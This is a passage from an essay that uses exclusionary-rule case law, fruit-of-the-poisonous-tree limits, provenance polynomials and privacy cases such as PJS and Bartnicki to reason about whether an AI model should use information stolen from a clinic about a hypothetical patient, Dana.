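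In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to allow evidence found because of a database error. An investigator in Alabama arrested Bennie Dean Herring because a neighbouring county's computer listed an active warrant, and found methamphetamine and a pistol. The warrant had been recalled five months earlier, but nobody had updated the record. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, police conduct must be deliberate enough for exclusion to deter it, and blameworthy enough for that deterrence to justify the harm to the justice system. Justice Ginsburg replied that the threat of liability makes careless people more careful, so exclusion would give sheriffs a reason to keep accurate records.

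Pizzi (2013) explains that the Court uses deterrence to decide both whether the exclusionary rule should cover new settings and whether to make exceptions. The rule still applies to flagrant misconduct. The textbook chapter *When Does the Exclusionary Rule Apply?* concludes that recent decisions have narrowed the rule without abolishing it.

### Evidence stolen by private people

The limit that matters most for the clinic's file predates these exceptions. In 1920, a group of oil and gas companies dismissed an executive called McDowell for alleged fraud. Detectives took charge of his Pittsburgh office, and while they were there somebody blew open two safes and forced open his desk. His former employers later gave a letter from the desk to the Justice Department, which planned to use his papers to prosecute him. A trial judge ordered the government to return them, reasoning that it shouldn't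 use stolen property after the owner had asked for it back.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, and no federal official had taken part in the theft or known about it until months later. McDowell could seek redress from the people who took his papers, but the prosecutors could keep the papers. Justice Brandeis, joined by Justice Holmes, dissented. He accepted that the Constitution might not require returning the papers, but thought that officials who knowingly used stolen papers would offend ordinary people's sense of decency and weaken respect for the law.

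The same reasoning covers a hacker with no connection to the government. If Dana's file showed that she had forged prescriptions, the exclusionary rule would not stop prosecutors from using it against her, although medical confidentiality laws might. An assistant that refused all hacked material would therefore be following a stricter rule than American criminal courts do. Brandeis's dissent supports such a refusal better than the exclusionary rule does.

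### Courts that weigh, and the bar on torture

Canadian judges consider the reputation of the justice system. Section 24(2) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms requires them to exclude evidence obtained by violating someone's Charter rights if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. In *R v Grant* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada set out three questions for deciding this:

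- How serious was the state's misconduct?
- How much did the breach affect the accused's protected interests?
- How strong is society's interest in deciding the case on its merits?

Toronto police had detained Donnohue Grant in the street without adequate grounds, and he told them that he had a gun. The Court admitted the gun, partly because the law on detention had been unclear and the officers' mistake was understandable. On the same day, in *R v Harrison*, it excluded 35 kilograms of cocaine that an officer had found by stopping and searching a car without proper grounds. The officer had then given misleading testimony about the search. The cocaine was reliable evidence of a serious crime, but the Court thought that condoning such conduct would do more damage to the justice system in the long run than excluding the evidence.

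An assistant could ask similar questions about Dana's file. It could judge from the contents how much a disclosure would affect her, and from the user's request how much good the information might do. Only the question about misconduct requires knowing the file's history, and the assistant often knows least about that. A balancing test could therefore work mostly as a content rule.

The European Court of Human Rights looks at the fairness of the whole trial and leaves most rules on evidence to national law. In *Schenk v Switzerland* (1988), Pierre Schenk was accused of hiring a man to kill his wife. The man had recorded a phone call with Schenk without the authorisation that Swiss law required. The Court found no violation of the right to a fair trial, because Schenk had been able to challenge the recording's authenticity and oppose its use, and the Swiss courts had other evidence against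 him.

The Court is much stricter about evidence obtained through ill-treatment. In *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010), police had threatened a kidnapper with severe pain to make him say where he had hidden a boy, who was already dead. The German trial court excluded his early confessions but used physical evidence found as a result of the threat, and he confessed again at the trial. The European Court held that the threat was inhuman treatment, but that the trial was fair because the conviction rested on the new confession. It also said that using statements obtained through torture or inhuman treatment automatically makes a trial unfair, however useful they are.

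British judges reached a similar view in *A v Home Secretary* (2005). The government wanted to use information in a terrorism detention case even if foreign officials might have obtained it through torture. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that no British court could admit evidence obtained through torture, whoever had carried it out. This rule goes further than *Burdeau* because it covers wrongs that the British state didn't commit. But it applies only to legal proceedings. Several of the judges accepted that ministers or police could act on the same information to prevent an attack, even though the state couldn't use it to prove a case against someone.

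### Whether refusal would deter anyone

Refusing to use wrongly obtained information deters wrongdoers only if they want it used, find out that the use will be refused, and can't easily get the same benefit elsewhere. Police officers meet these conditions fairly well when they search for evidence to use in court, but badly when they search for another reason, such as getting drugs or guns off the street, because losing a conviction then matters less to them.

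Even for the police, the evidence that exclusion deters unlawful searches is weaker than one might expect after a century. *Exclusionary Rule*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that after *Mapp*, warrants in major cities rose from a handful to hundreds a year in states that had not previously excluded wrongly obtained evidence. Police training programmes also began to cover search law. Bandes (2018) finds reason to think that officers had no training in it before courts threatened to exclude evidence. This is decent evidence that police departments responded to the rule, but weaker evidence that they carried out fewer unlawful searches, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of *Mapp* from everything else that changed in the 1960s, and officers can get a warrant without becoming more careful about the searches they do without one.

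Atkins and Rubin (2003), in *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, used a better comparison. Before *Mapp*, 24 states admitted unlawfully obtained evidence and 24 excluded it, so the decision changed the rule in only half of them. Atkins and Rubin predicted that police in the states that had to change would replace some searches with less effective methods, and that crime would rise. Their analysis of crime rates supported this, which suggests that the rule affected how police worked. But they measured crime, not compliance with the Constitution, and police may have given up lawful searches as well as unlawful ones. The two groups of states may also have differed in other ways that affected crime.

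*Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule* studies the officers themselves, examining their knowledge of search law separately from their willingness to obey it. The distinction is useful because the threat of exclusion can discourage an officer from knowingly breaking a rule, but it can do little about a rule the officer has misunderstood except encourage better training.

Researchers have measured how many cases are lost to the exclusionary rule more precisely than how much the rule deters police misconduct. *Leon* cites a 1983 study by Thomas Davies, which estimated that the rule prevented prosecution or conviction in between 0.6% and 2.35% of felony arrests, and in between 2.8% and 7.1% of drug arrests. The Court said these small percentages still represented a large number of people. It also repeated an earlier observation that no researcher had established with any assurance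 whether the rule deters. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but called the Court's judgment about deterrence provisional. He also noted that good data are scarce because, with the rule in force, researchers can't easily observe how police would behave without it.

An assistant's refusal affects the wrongdoer much less than a court's exclusion of evidence does. The person who hacked the clinic has no case to lose when an assistant declines to summarise Dana's file for a stranger, and will almost certainly never hear about it. A company could publish its policy so that hackers knew about it in advance, but they would also know that people can read the files themselves or use another assistant. *Mapp* describes a similar problem from the years when only some courts excluded evidence. Federal officers who couldn't use illegally seized evidence in their own courts would "step across the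 street" and give it to a state prosecutor. The Supreme Court could solve this by binding every court in the country, but no single AI company can bind its competitors, let alone people who run models on their own computers.

Deterrence makes more sense when the user is also the person who took the information. Suppose Dana's partner copied ten years of messages from her phone and asks an assistant to find every mention of another man. A refusal blocks the use the partner wants, and the partner learns of it at once. Searching thousands of messages by hand would take days, so the refusal also removes much of the benefit of copying them. If the partner has only one short message and wants to know what a word means, refusing would deter very little.

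### Whether an assistant has integrity to protect

The integrity argument applies even if excluding evidence changes no one's behaviour. Brennan thought a court that uses the results of an unlawful search becomes a partner in it. This requires a close relationship between the wrongdoer and the institution that benefits. Police and courts both belong to the state, so the state would be using its own lawbreaking to punish someone. The Supreme Court has since mostly stopped treating integrity as a separate argument from deterrence. In *Leon*, it held that whether admitting evidence damages a court's integrity is essentially the same question as whether excluding it would deter unlawful searches.

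A court belongs to the same state as the police, but an AI company that had nothing to do with the break-in has no such connection to the thief. Its assistant doesn't convict anybody or speak for the public, and it can normally summarise a document without approving of how somebody obtained it. If the company had itself broken into the clinic to collect training data, it would profit from its own wrong, and Brennan's argument would apply with most of its original force. The argument therefore applies better to how developers acquire data than to what their assistants do with files that strangers have stolen.

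A defender could reply that Brandeis and the House of Lords didn't require the institution to have committed the wrong itself. Brandeis objected to officials knowingly keeping the proceeds of a private theft, and the Lords objected to evidence from torture by foreign governments. This reply has some merit, since an assistant that sorted intimate photographs from a hacked phone would be taking part in something indecent, even if the hacker never knew. But both examples involve courts or officials using state power against the victim, and torture is far worse than most thefts of information. The argument also seems to depend on what the assistant is helping with, because helping the clinic's security team work out which patients to warn is much harder to call indecent.

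### Whether hacked documents are less reliable

Courts exclude some evidence mainly because it may be inaccurate. People under torture may say whatever will make it stop, which is a good reason to doubt their confessions. This reason applies only when the wrongdoing could have affected what the evidence shows, and an unlawful search usually doesn't change that. Drugs in a drawer are the same drugs whether or not the officer had a warrant. In *Leon*, the Court called such evidence "inherently trustworthy", which is why excluding it seemed such a serious loss.

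Hacked documents are often more like the drugs than the confession in how reliable they are. Dana's doctor wrote the clinic's notes to treat her and didn't expect outsiders to read them, so they are probably a better guide to her health than what she told a newspaper. If reliability were the only concern, an assistant might have reason to prefer the stolen notes to the interview.

Somebody may have changed the file after taking it. A hacker who wants to embarrass Dana could add a false diagnosis to hundreds of genuine pages, and the genuine pages would make it more convincing. In *Schenk*, the defendant could at least dispute the recording in front of a judge, but Dana can't dispute a file in a conversation she doesn't know about. So an assistant should be careful about treating such a file as accurate, and should tell the user when it can't confirm that the contents are genuine. But it should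 be equally careful with an anonymous document that nobody stole. If the clinic publicly confirmed that the posted files were genuine, this reason for caution would mostly disappear, although the theft would be just as wrong.

### What refusal gives the victim

*Weeks* and *Mapp* treated exclusion as part of the rights of the person searched. If the government can use whatever it finds, a right against unlawful searches is worth much less. Ginsburg defended a version of this view in her *Herring* dissent, which describes exclusion as putting the government back in the position it would have been in without the unlawful search. The majority in *Calandra* objected that exclusion can't restore privacy once the police have invaded it.

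Both descriptions are partly right. Exclusion saved Mapp from a prison sentence based on what the police saw in her home, but the police still knew what they had seen. Exclusion restores the victim's position against a particular opponent, in her case the state.

An assistant can do something similar for Dana only when the user has power over her. If an employer asks whether the hacked files mention her, a refusal may protect her job. It doesn't make the diagnosis secret again, and the employer may find it out by other means, but it denies the employer one way to use the theft against her. American courts also limit who may object to evidence, which is why the police could use the letter from Dana's flat against her brother. An assistant that followed this reasoning might refuse to use the files against a patient but still help a journalist examine whether the clinic had overcharged its patients.

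Dana may also want the assistant to use the file. Courts normally exclude evidence after the defendant objects, as when Weeks asked for his letters back. A defendant who would benefit from unlawfully seized evidence can choose not to object. After the break-in, Dana might paste her own stolen record into an assistant and ask what strangers can now learn about her. A rule against using the file for anyone would prevent the assistant from helping Dana, the person the rule was supposed to protect.

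### Deciding without a judge or a wrongdoer

When a defendant asks an American court to exclude evidence, a judge can question the officers, examine the warrant and hear both sides' arguments, and a higher court can correct mistakes. The judges in *Herring* knew which clerk had checked which database and how many minutes passed before somebody noticed the error. An assistant usually hears only from the user. Dana and the hacker aren't there to object or answer questions, and the user may not know where the file came from or may have reasons to lie. Fine distinctions between deliberate, reckless and careless acquisition are therefore a poor basis for an assistant's rule. An assistant can more reasonably respond to facts it can see, such as a web page that advertises the files as stolen or a user who admits to having taken them.

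Exclusion also mainly hurts the side that broke the law. When the police search unlawfully, the prosecution loses evidence, although the public is harmed too if a guilty person goes free. When an assistant refuses, the user loses its help and the hacker loses nothing. That user might be an insurer looking for a reason to reject Dana, but could also be a nurse trying to find out which patients' records had been altered. Since a refusal can't punish the hacker, it has to be justified by what it prevents the user from doing.

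The assistant has no judge to rule on where a file came from, so it also needs a default for cases where the origin is unclear. The House of Lords split over how to handle such doubt in *A v Home Secretary*. Four judges would exclude a statement only if torture had more likely than not produced it. The other three thought a real risk of torture should be enough, because a detainee who can't see the evidence would struggle to prove where it came from. Dana would have similar trouble proving the source of an unlabelled page of her medical record that someone pastes in. Under the majority's standard, the assistant would usually help, since it would seldom have enough evidence that the page was probably stolen. The minority's standard would often make it refuse, even when the user is a relative whom Dana has asked for help.

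## How far the taint travels to copies, conclusions and published facts

An assistant that has good reason to think somebody stole the clinic's files may never see the files themselves. A user might paste in a copy, a summary, a conclusion that someone drew from one page, or a newspaper article that repeats the conclusion. A provenance rule treats information as tainted if someone acquired it wrongfully. People could avoid the rule by retyping the files if only the originals were tainted, but a rule that covered everything the theft led to would eventually cover facts that everybody knows. American courts have been looking for a sensible stopping point since 1920.

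### From stolen papers to what people learn from them

Federal officers arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father. While they were in custody, Justice Department officials and a marshal went to their lumber company and took all its books and papers, with no legal authority. Prosecutors copied the useful papers and based a new indictment on them. A judge ordered the originals returned, but the prosecutors then subpoenaed them, since they now knew what to ask for. When the Silverthornes refused to hand them over, the judge fined the company $250 and ordered Frederick jailed until he complied.

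In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. U.S.* (1920), the Supreme Court reversed that judgment. The government had condemned the seizure but still wanted to use what it had learned. Justice Holmes objected that this would protect the physical papers but let officials use what they had read in them. He also wrote that the facts do not "become sacred and inaccessible", and that prosecutors may prove them if they learn of them from an independent source, meaning one that does not depend on the wrongful acquisition.

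Holmes's reasoning also covers copies. A photograph, translation or summary of Dana's file gives its reader the same advantage as the file, so it should have the same status. The doctrine itself would not apply to Dana, though. Holmes pointed out that the seizure was not the act of a stranger, since the government had planned or approved it, and a year later *Burdeau* let prosecutors keep papers that private people had stolen. An assistant's developer can still borrow the courts' reasoning about how taint spreads.

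Two later cases settled, in principle, how far the taint spreads. In *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a case about illegal wiretaps, the Court called derived evidence "fruit of the poisonous tree" but accepted that its connection to the original wrong can become too weak to justify exclusion. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), officers had illegally arrested a man who came back voluntarily several days later and confessed. He would not have confessed without the arrest, but the Court admitted the confession because the police had not obtained it by exploiting the arrest. Exclusion therefore requires a causal link to the wrong, but that link alone is not enough.

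### Where American courts stop

One limit on the taint is the independent source that Holmes mentioned. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse without a warrant and saw bales wrapped in burlap. They left, got a warrant about eight hours later without mentioning what they had seen, and seized 270 bales of marijuana. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use the bales if the second search was independent of the first, meaning that seeing the bales had neither prompted the agents to seek the warrant nor helped them persuade the magistrate. The trial judge had never decided whether the agents would have sought a warrant if they had not seen the bales, so the Court sent the case back.

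Justice Marshall dissented because he thought independence would be too easy to fake. Officers could search first, apply for a warrant only if they found something, and then testify that they had always meant to apply. He wanted proof from facts that a court could check. For an assistant, that proof might be a log showing that the assistant found Dana's newspaper interview before it opened the hacked file.

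Courts also admit evidence that the police would have found lawfully anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a ten-year-old girl had disappeared in Des Moines on Christmas Eve 1968. Williams, the suspect, surrendered in another city, and the police promised his lawyer that they wouldn't question him on the drive back. On the drive, a detective violated Williams's right to a lawyer by urging him to let the girl's parents give her a Christian burial. Williams then led the officers to her body.

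But 200 volunteers were already searching for her. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, one team was two and a half miles from the body when the organisers suspended the search after Williams offered to cooperate. A witness estimated that the volunteers would have needed another three to five hours to find it. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence about the body because the prosecution had shown that the volunteers would more likely than not have found it. The aim was to leave the police in the same position as if the misconduct had not happened, not a worse one. The prosecution didn't have to show that the detective had acted in good faith.

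The remaining limit, attenuation, covers evidence whose connection to the wrong is remote or interrupted. Under *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), judges consider how much time passed, what happened in between, and how deliberate or flagrant the misconduct was. Police had arrested Brown without adequate grounds in order to question him, and he confessed less than two hours later. The Court excluded the confession.

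In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer was watching a house because of an anonymous tip about drugs. When Edward Strieff left the house, the officer stopped him without adequate grounds. A dispatcher told the officer that Strieff had an outstanding warrant for a traffic violation, so he arrested Strieff, searched him and found methamphetamine. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the drugs could be used as evidence. Only minutes had passed between the stop and the search, which counted in Strieff's favour. But the warrant was valid, predated the investigation and obliged the officer to make the arrest, and the majority thought he had been negligent at worst.

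Justice Sotomayor replied that the officer had learned of the warrant only by making the illegal stop. She also doubted that finding one was a surprise, since Utah's database listed more than 180,000 warrants for minor offences. Justice Kagan made a similar point using accident law, where an event breaks the chain of causation only if nobody could have foreseen it.

The three limits differ in purpose. Under *Murray* and *Nix*, courts try to work out what the police would have had if they had obeyed the law. Attenuation can leave the police better off than that, because without the illegal stop the officer would not have found the drugs when he did. A notation developed for databases makes this difference easier to see.

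### Sources as a sum of products

When a database answers a question, it combines rows of stored data, and its users may want to know what would happen to the answer if one of the rows turned out to be unreliable. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, proposed giving every row its own letter and attaching a polynomial to each answer. The rules are short:

- If an answer needs two sources together, multiply their letters.
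- If there are alternative routes to the answer, add them.
- If a source is unavailable, replace its letter with 0.

Ordinary arithmetic does the rest, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0 and adding 0 changes nothing. The "semiring" in the title is a set of values with this kind of addition and multiplication but no requirement that subtraction be possible. *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) uses the same general definition, which in plain notation is

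provenance of a fact = sum, over every way of deriving it, of the product of the sources used.

It may seem simpler to list the sources behind each answer, but Green and colleagues show why a list is not enough. In their example, two answers both depend on rows *r* and *s*, so their lists are identical. The polynomials are different:

- First answer: 2*r*² + *rs*
- Second answer: 2*s*² + *rs*

The first polynomial means that there are three ways to derive the first answer. Two use row *r* twice, and the third uses *r* and *s* once each. If *r* is unreliable and we set it to 0, the first answer disappears, but 2*s*² remains of the second. Someone with only the lists would have to reject both answers or keep both.

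Now suppose that the clinic's hacked record, *h*, gives a phone number and a diagnosis but no name. A public phone directory, *p*, shows that the number is Dana's. Anyone who has both can work out her diagnosis, and neither is enough alone. Dana has also described her diagnosis in a newspaper interview, *q*. The provenance of the diagnosis is then

*h·p* + *q*

Setting the tainted source to 0 gives

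0·*p* + *q* = *q*

The diagnosis remains usable because of the interview. The directory does too, since its own provenance is just *p*. An assistant can still use it to look up Dana's number, even though someone else once combined it with a stolen record.

The result changes if the interview happened only because of the hack. Perhaps a reporter saw the posted files and phoned Dana, who then agreed to talk. If *r* stands for what she told the reporter, *q* becomes *h·r*, and the diagnosis has the provenance

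*h·p* + *h·r*

With *h* set to 0, both terms are 0 and nothing survives.

### When a reason for looking counts as a source

The arithmetic is reliable, but the notation doesn't help us decide whether to write *q* or *h·r*. In an ordinary database, *h·r* would mean that the answer combines data from both places. Dana's interview doesn't depend on the hacked record in this way, because she knows her own diagnosis and a reader can learn it from the interview alone. We should write *h·r* only if we think a reason for looking counts as a source.

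Under *Murray*, the warrant would not have been independent if the agents had sought it because of the bales. Without that condition, anyone could read stolen information, note where the same facts appear lawfully, and cite only those places. The Silverthorne prosecutors did nearly this when they used their copies to write the subpoenas.

If an assistant follows *Murray*, taint belongs to a particular route to a fact rather than to the fact itself. Suppose Dana gave her interview ten years before the hack. One user asks an assistant about her career, and it finds the interview through an ordinary search. Another user pastes in her hacked record, and the assistant finds the same interview while searching for public confirmation. Oddly, the provenance is *q* in the first conversation and *h·r* in the second, even though the assistant could quote the same sentence from the same newspaper in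 both.

This is reasonable in a trial, where the point is to deny the police an advantage they gained by breaking the law. It makes less sense when Dana disclosed her diagnosis in a public interview a decade ago. The hack gave the second user the idea of searching for the interview, but Dana seems to lose nothing if the assistant quotes it. The *Murray* condition matters much more when the public source is obscure, such as a single line in an old court file that nobody would have looked for without the stolen record.

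### What the polynomials leave out

The notation can't express inevitable discovery, because that doctrine depends on a route nobody completed. In *Nix*, the police found the body through Williams's statements. If *w* stands for those statements, the provenance is *w*, and setting it to 0 leaves nothing. To reach the Court's result, we would have to write *w* + *v*, where *v* is the volunteers' search, but the volunteers never reached the body. The Court said that the independent source doctrine did not apply, and judges could add *v* only because witnesses had convinced them that the volunteers would have found the body.

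Database researchers have worked on the related problem of explaining why an answer is missing. *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) explains that the original polynomials cover only positive queries, which ask what follows from the data that are present. In *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, Tannen (2017) wrote that it was still not clear how to track negative information, which is needed to explain a missing answer. *PUG* (2018), a later system, produces "why-not" explanations. A method of this kind might identify the missing step in *Nix*, that no team had searched the right ditch, but it could not establish that a team would have searched it by evening.

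Inevitable discovery is also an easy excuse for an assistant, which can run dozens of searches in a minute and could claim that it would have found almost anything public. In *Nix*, the search organiser had divided maps into grids, had the map for the next county ready, and had told the teams to check places like the one where the body lay. An assistant has rarely made a comparable plan before it saw the hacked file. It could run the search now to test the claim, but the file would have prompted that search, which is the problem in *Murray*.

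Attenuation also fails to fit because it comes in degrees, whereas setting *h* to 0 removes everything that depends on it, whether one step away or fifty. Tannen describes a softer version that gives each source a confidence score between 0 and 1. It multiplies the scores of sources used together and, where there are alternatives, takes the highest. In one of his examples, two routes score 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the answer scores 0.72.

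Such scores can't represent attenuation if we use them to measure how clean a source is. Attenuation requires that something can be cleaner than a source it depends on. The confession in *Wong Sun*, for example, was acceptable even though it depended on an arrest that was not. But multiplying by a number no greater than 1 can never raise a score. If the hacked record scores 0.2 and the directory scores 1, a conclusion drawn from both scores 0.2, and nothing that depends on the record can score higher. The polynomial also contains only the sources and how often each route uses them, so it leaves out how many days passed and what the officers intended. Someone could invent a formula that included these, but they would have to choose the numbers, and judges disagree about that choice.

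The table compares the simple rule of setting the tainted source to 0 with the Supreme Court's decisions. As in *Murray*, a reason for looking counts as a source.

| Case | Provenance of the evidence | With the tainted source at 0 | The Court's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silverthorne* | seizure · subpoena | 0 | Exclude |
| *Murray*, if the agents would have sought a warrant anyway | entry + warrant | warrant | Admit |
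| *Murray*, if the entry prompted the warrant | entry + entry · warrant | 0 | Exclude |
| *Wong Sun* | arrest · voluntary return | 0 | Admit the confession |
| *Nix* | statements | 0 | Admit |
| *Strieff* | stop · old warrant | 0 | Admit |

### One case, different answers

*Strieff* shows that the limits can lead to different results on the same facts. The Court could admit the drugs only under attenuation. They had no independent source, because the illegal stop led the officer to them. Inevitable discovery would probably have failed too, because although the police might eventually have arrested Strieff on the traffic warrant, nobody could say that he would have had the same drugs in his pocket.

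American law avoids a contradiction here because a prosecutor needs only one of the exceptions. A developer writing instructions for an assistant has to say explicitly that one is enough. "Do not use anything that depends on a hack" and "ignore remote connections to a hack" are both sensible instructions, but they conflict over the interview Dana gave after the reporter phoned her. The first forbids using the interview because it depends entirely on the hack, but the second permits it because Dana's choice to speak makes the connection remote, much as the man's choice to come back did in *Wong Sun*.

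The second answer is better in this case. The main reason to avoid the hacked records is that Dana didn't choose to disclose them, but she did choose to give the interview. That choice would count for much less if the reporter had told her the paper would print the stolen record whether she talked or not.

The independent source rule, at least in its simple form, is the easiest of the three limits for an assistant to apply. It can check whether its other sources would support the fact without the hacked file. The other two require it to judge what would have happened under different circumstances, or how badly a stranger behaved.

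### When everyone has reported the fact

Suppose Dana is a famous actress. After the break-in, one website reports her diagnosis, and within a week hundreds of newspapers and broadcasters have repeated it. Dana has said nothing. Each report depends on the hacked record, so the provenance of the diagnosis is a sum of hundreds of terms that all contain *h*, and setting *h* to 0 still makes the sum 0. Under the strict rule, an assistant could not explain why Dana had left a film, even to a user who had just watched the story on the evening news.

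That looks absurd. The obvious solution is to say that publication ends the taint, and there is a reasonable argument for it. The wrong to Dana was that people learned something she had told only her doctor, and an assistant can't keep it secret now that it is public. A refusal would delay the user by a few seconds and make the assistant less useful for discussing current events. A policy of refusing would also require the assistant to trace every widely known fact back to its first disclosure, which is often impossible.

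The reply is that such a rule rewards laundering, because a thief would need only one willing publisher. Once a gossip site had posted the diagnosis, a second site could say that it was already public, and a newspaper could then point to both. Only the first publisher, the one that cared least, would have to justify disclosing a secret. Kagan's objection in *Strieff* also applies here. Anyone who posts a famous actress's medical file expects the press to report it, so the coverage is hardly an unforeseen event that breaks the causal chain.

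Requiring wide publication instead of any publication makes laundering harder, but it also leaves people with less protection the more thoroughly a thief exposes them.

### Secrecy and intrusion in English law

An English case from 2016 followed this pattern closely, although nobody had hacked anything. PJS, as the courts called him, worked in entertainment, was married to a well-known person in the same business and had young children. He had had sexual encounters with someone called AB, and on one occasion with AB and AB's partner. That January, AB and the partner took the story to the *Sun on Sunday*. PJS sued, and the Court of Appeal issued a temporary injunction against publication.

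According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *PJS v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2016), the injunction held for eleven weeks. AB then took steps to get the story published in the United States, where a magazine named everyone involved on 6 April. At the request of PJS's lawyers, the magazine kept the story from online readers outside the country, but the details soon appeared on numerous websites and on social media. On 12 April, the *Sun on Sunday*'s publisher asked the Court of Appeal to lift the injunction because the information was now public, an argument it could make even if it had played no part in the disclosures.

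The Court of Appeal agreed to lift the injunction. It accepted that the story was still private in one sense, since it was about intimate sexual matters and many people hadn't heard it. But it thought that the friends, relatives and business contacts of PJS and his spouse already knew, and that new websites would keep replacing any that were taken down. It also thought that a court should not forbid people to say what was common knowledge. PJS might still win damages, but he was no longer likely to win a permanent ban.

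The Supreme Court restored the injunction until trial, with Lord Toulson dissenting. The majority distinguished secrecy from intrusion. A claim based on confidentiality protects a secret, so it usually fails once the secret is out. The Church Times gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, which the government could not keep suppressing after people had read it elsewhere. A claim based on privacy also protects people from intrusion into their lives, and each new publication can intrude again. Lord Neuberger, quoted by the media law blog Inforrm (2016), thought the internet coverage had severely damaged PJS's claim to confidentiality and perhaps destroyed it, but he was not convinced that it had done much to weaken the claim about intrusion.

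The judges also thought the form of publication mattered. The UKSC Blog's case comment reports that they saw a "qualitative difference" between what was already online and the "media storm" that would follow if English newspapers were free to print the story. They were partly concerned for PJS's children, who had done nothing wrong and would have to live with the coverage. The Court also found no public interest in the story, beyond the interest some people take in celebrities' sex lives, and doubted that damages after publication would be much of a remedy.

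English courts have, however, refused privacy injunctions when the facts were already very widely known, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. *PJS* also concerned what should happen before a trial, so the newspaper could still have tried to justify publication later.

The distinction answers the laundering problem better than counting publishers does, because if intrusion is a separate wrong, publishing the story in one country does not entitle everyone else to repeat it. But it does this by making the original acquisition much less important. If a newspaper wanted to put Dana's diagnosis on its front page every day for a month, her complaint about intrusion would be nearly as strong if the diagnosis had come from a court record. Once a hacked fact is widely known, most of the remaining reasons for restraint depend on its content and the harm of repeating it, so they resemble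 a content rule more than a provenance rule.

An assistant also intrudes differently from a newspaper. A front page reaches people who were not looking for the story, while an assistant usually answers someone who asked. If a user has read about Dana's diagnosis and asks what the disease is, the answer adds very little to the harm Dana has already suffered. It is different if the assistant brings up the diagnosis unprompted when a user wants help with a letter inviting Dana to speak at a school, or when a landlord asks only whether she pays her bills on time. The assistant would then be giving the fact a new use and possibly a new audience, which can still harm her despite the hundreds of earlier reports.

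Wide reporting of one fact doesn't affect the rest of the file, either. The press may have printed Dana's diagnosis but not her doctor's notes about her marriage, and those notes still have no source except *h*. The same is true of the records of the other patients, whom no newspaper has named. A user who asks an assistant to go through the posted files because "it's all public now" is right only about Dana's diagnosis.

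## What someone may do with information that another person stole

Someone who downloads the clinic's posted files has not broken into anything. Whether the law holds the break-in against them depends on the country, what the files say and what the person knew. It can also depend on a promise they made beforehand. Lawyers separate at least four roles:

- The taker breaks into the clinic's computers.
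- The helper pays for the break-in, asks for it or supplies a password.
- The knowing recipient gets the file from someone else and knows, or has reason to know, that somebody stole it.
- The innocent recipient gets it with no sign that anything is wrong, perhaps as an unlabelled page in an email.

"Reason to know" is a lower standard than knowledge. It covers people who had enough facts that a reasonable person would have realised the information was stolen, even if they chose not to think about it. People who steal information or help someone steal it are nearly always liable for something. Most of the disagreement is about people who receive information knowing it was stolen.

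### The phone call in *Bartnicki*

In 1993, a teachers' union in Pennsylvania was in a bitter pay dispute with a school board. Its chief negotiator, Bartnicki, phoned the union's president, Kane, from her car. Kane said that if the board didn't improve its offer, they would have to go to its members' homes and "blow off their front porches". Somebody intercepted and recorded the call, and the people who later broadcast it never learned who. Jack Yocum, who led a taxpayers' group opposed to the union, found the tape in his mailbox. He gave it to a radio commentator, Vopper, who played it on air.

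Federal wiretap law forbids people to disclose an intercepted call if they know or have reason to know that the interception was illegal. This is a provenance rule, because anyone who had learned the same words lawfully could repeat them. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court accepted that Yocum and Vopper had broken this law. It still ruled, six to three, that making them pay damages would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Three conditions protected them:

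- They had played no part in the interception.
- They had obtained the tape lawfully, since no law forbade them to receive it.
- The conversation was about a matter of public concern.

The government had defended the law partly as a way to deter illegal interceptions. The Court replied that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it, and it found no evidence that banning disclosure reduced interceptions. It took the privacy argument more seriously, acknowledging that disclosing a private conversation can be a greater intrusion than intercepting it. That supports the idea that using wrongfully acquired information continues the original violation. But the Court held that the public importance of the pay dispute outweighed privacy, so in effect the subject of the information mattered more than how it was obtained.

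In *Bartnicki*, the Court did not decide whether the law could punish people for disclosing trade secrets, "domestic gossip" or other purely private information. It did not protect publishers who obtain information unlawfully themselves. It also treated the separate ban on *using* an intercepted call as a regulation of conduct, not of speech. An insurer that raised Dana's premium because of a stolen record would therefore get little help from the decision, since it would be using the record without disclosing it.

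Two of the six justices in the majority wanted to limit the ruling to the facts of the case. Justice Breyer stressed in his concurrence, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Vulnerability Disclosures and Crime-Facilitating Speech*, that the call involved a threat of violence and that the speakers had chosen to take part in a public controversy. He contrasted it with a tape of an actress and a rock star having sex, which he did not consider a matter of legitimate public concern. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the ruling would make millions of people more guarded on the phone. He also pointed out that the law applied because of how someone had acquired a conversation, regardless of what was said in it.

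Dana's diagnosis is much closer to the sex tape than to the threat. A newspaper would have a far better case if it used the same files to show that the clinic had hidden hundreds of misdiagnoses, and it could do so without naming her.

American publishers still usually start with *Bartnicki*. The Student Press Law Center's *To publish or not to publish* (2026) considers a student journalist who receives a recording of an illegally intercepted call between a principal and a vice principal about a teacher accused of using drugs at work. It applies the three conditions and concludes that the student can "probably" use the recording. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that courts have sometimes disagreed about how broadly the decision applies. Courts consider, among other things, what the publisher knew about the illegal conduct and who committed it.

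### Knowing, asking and promising

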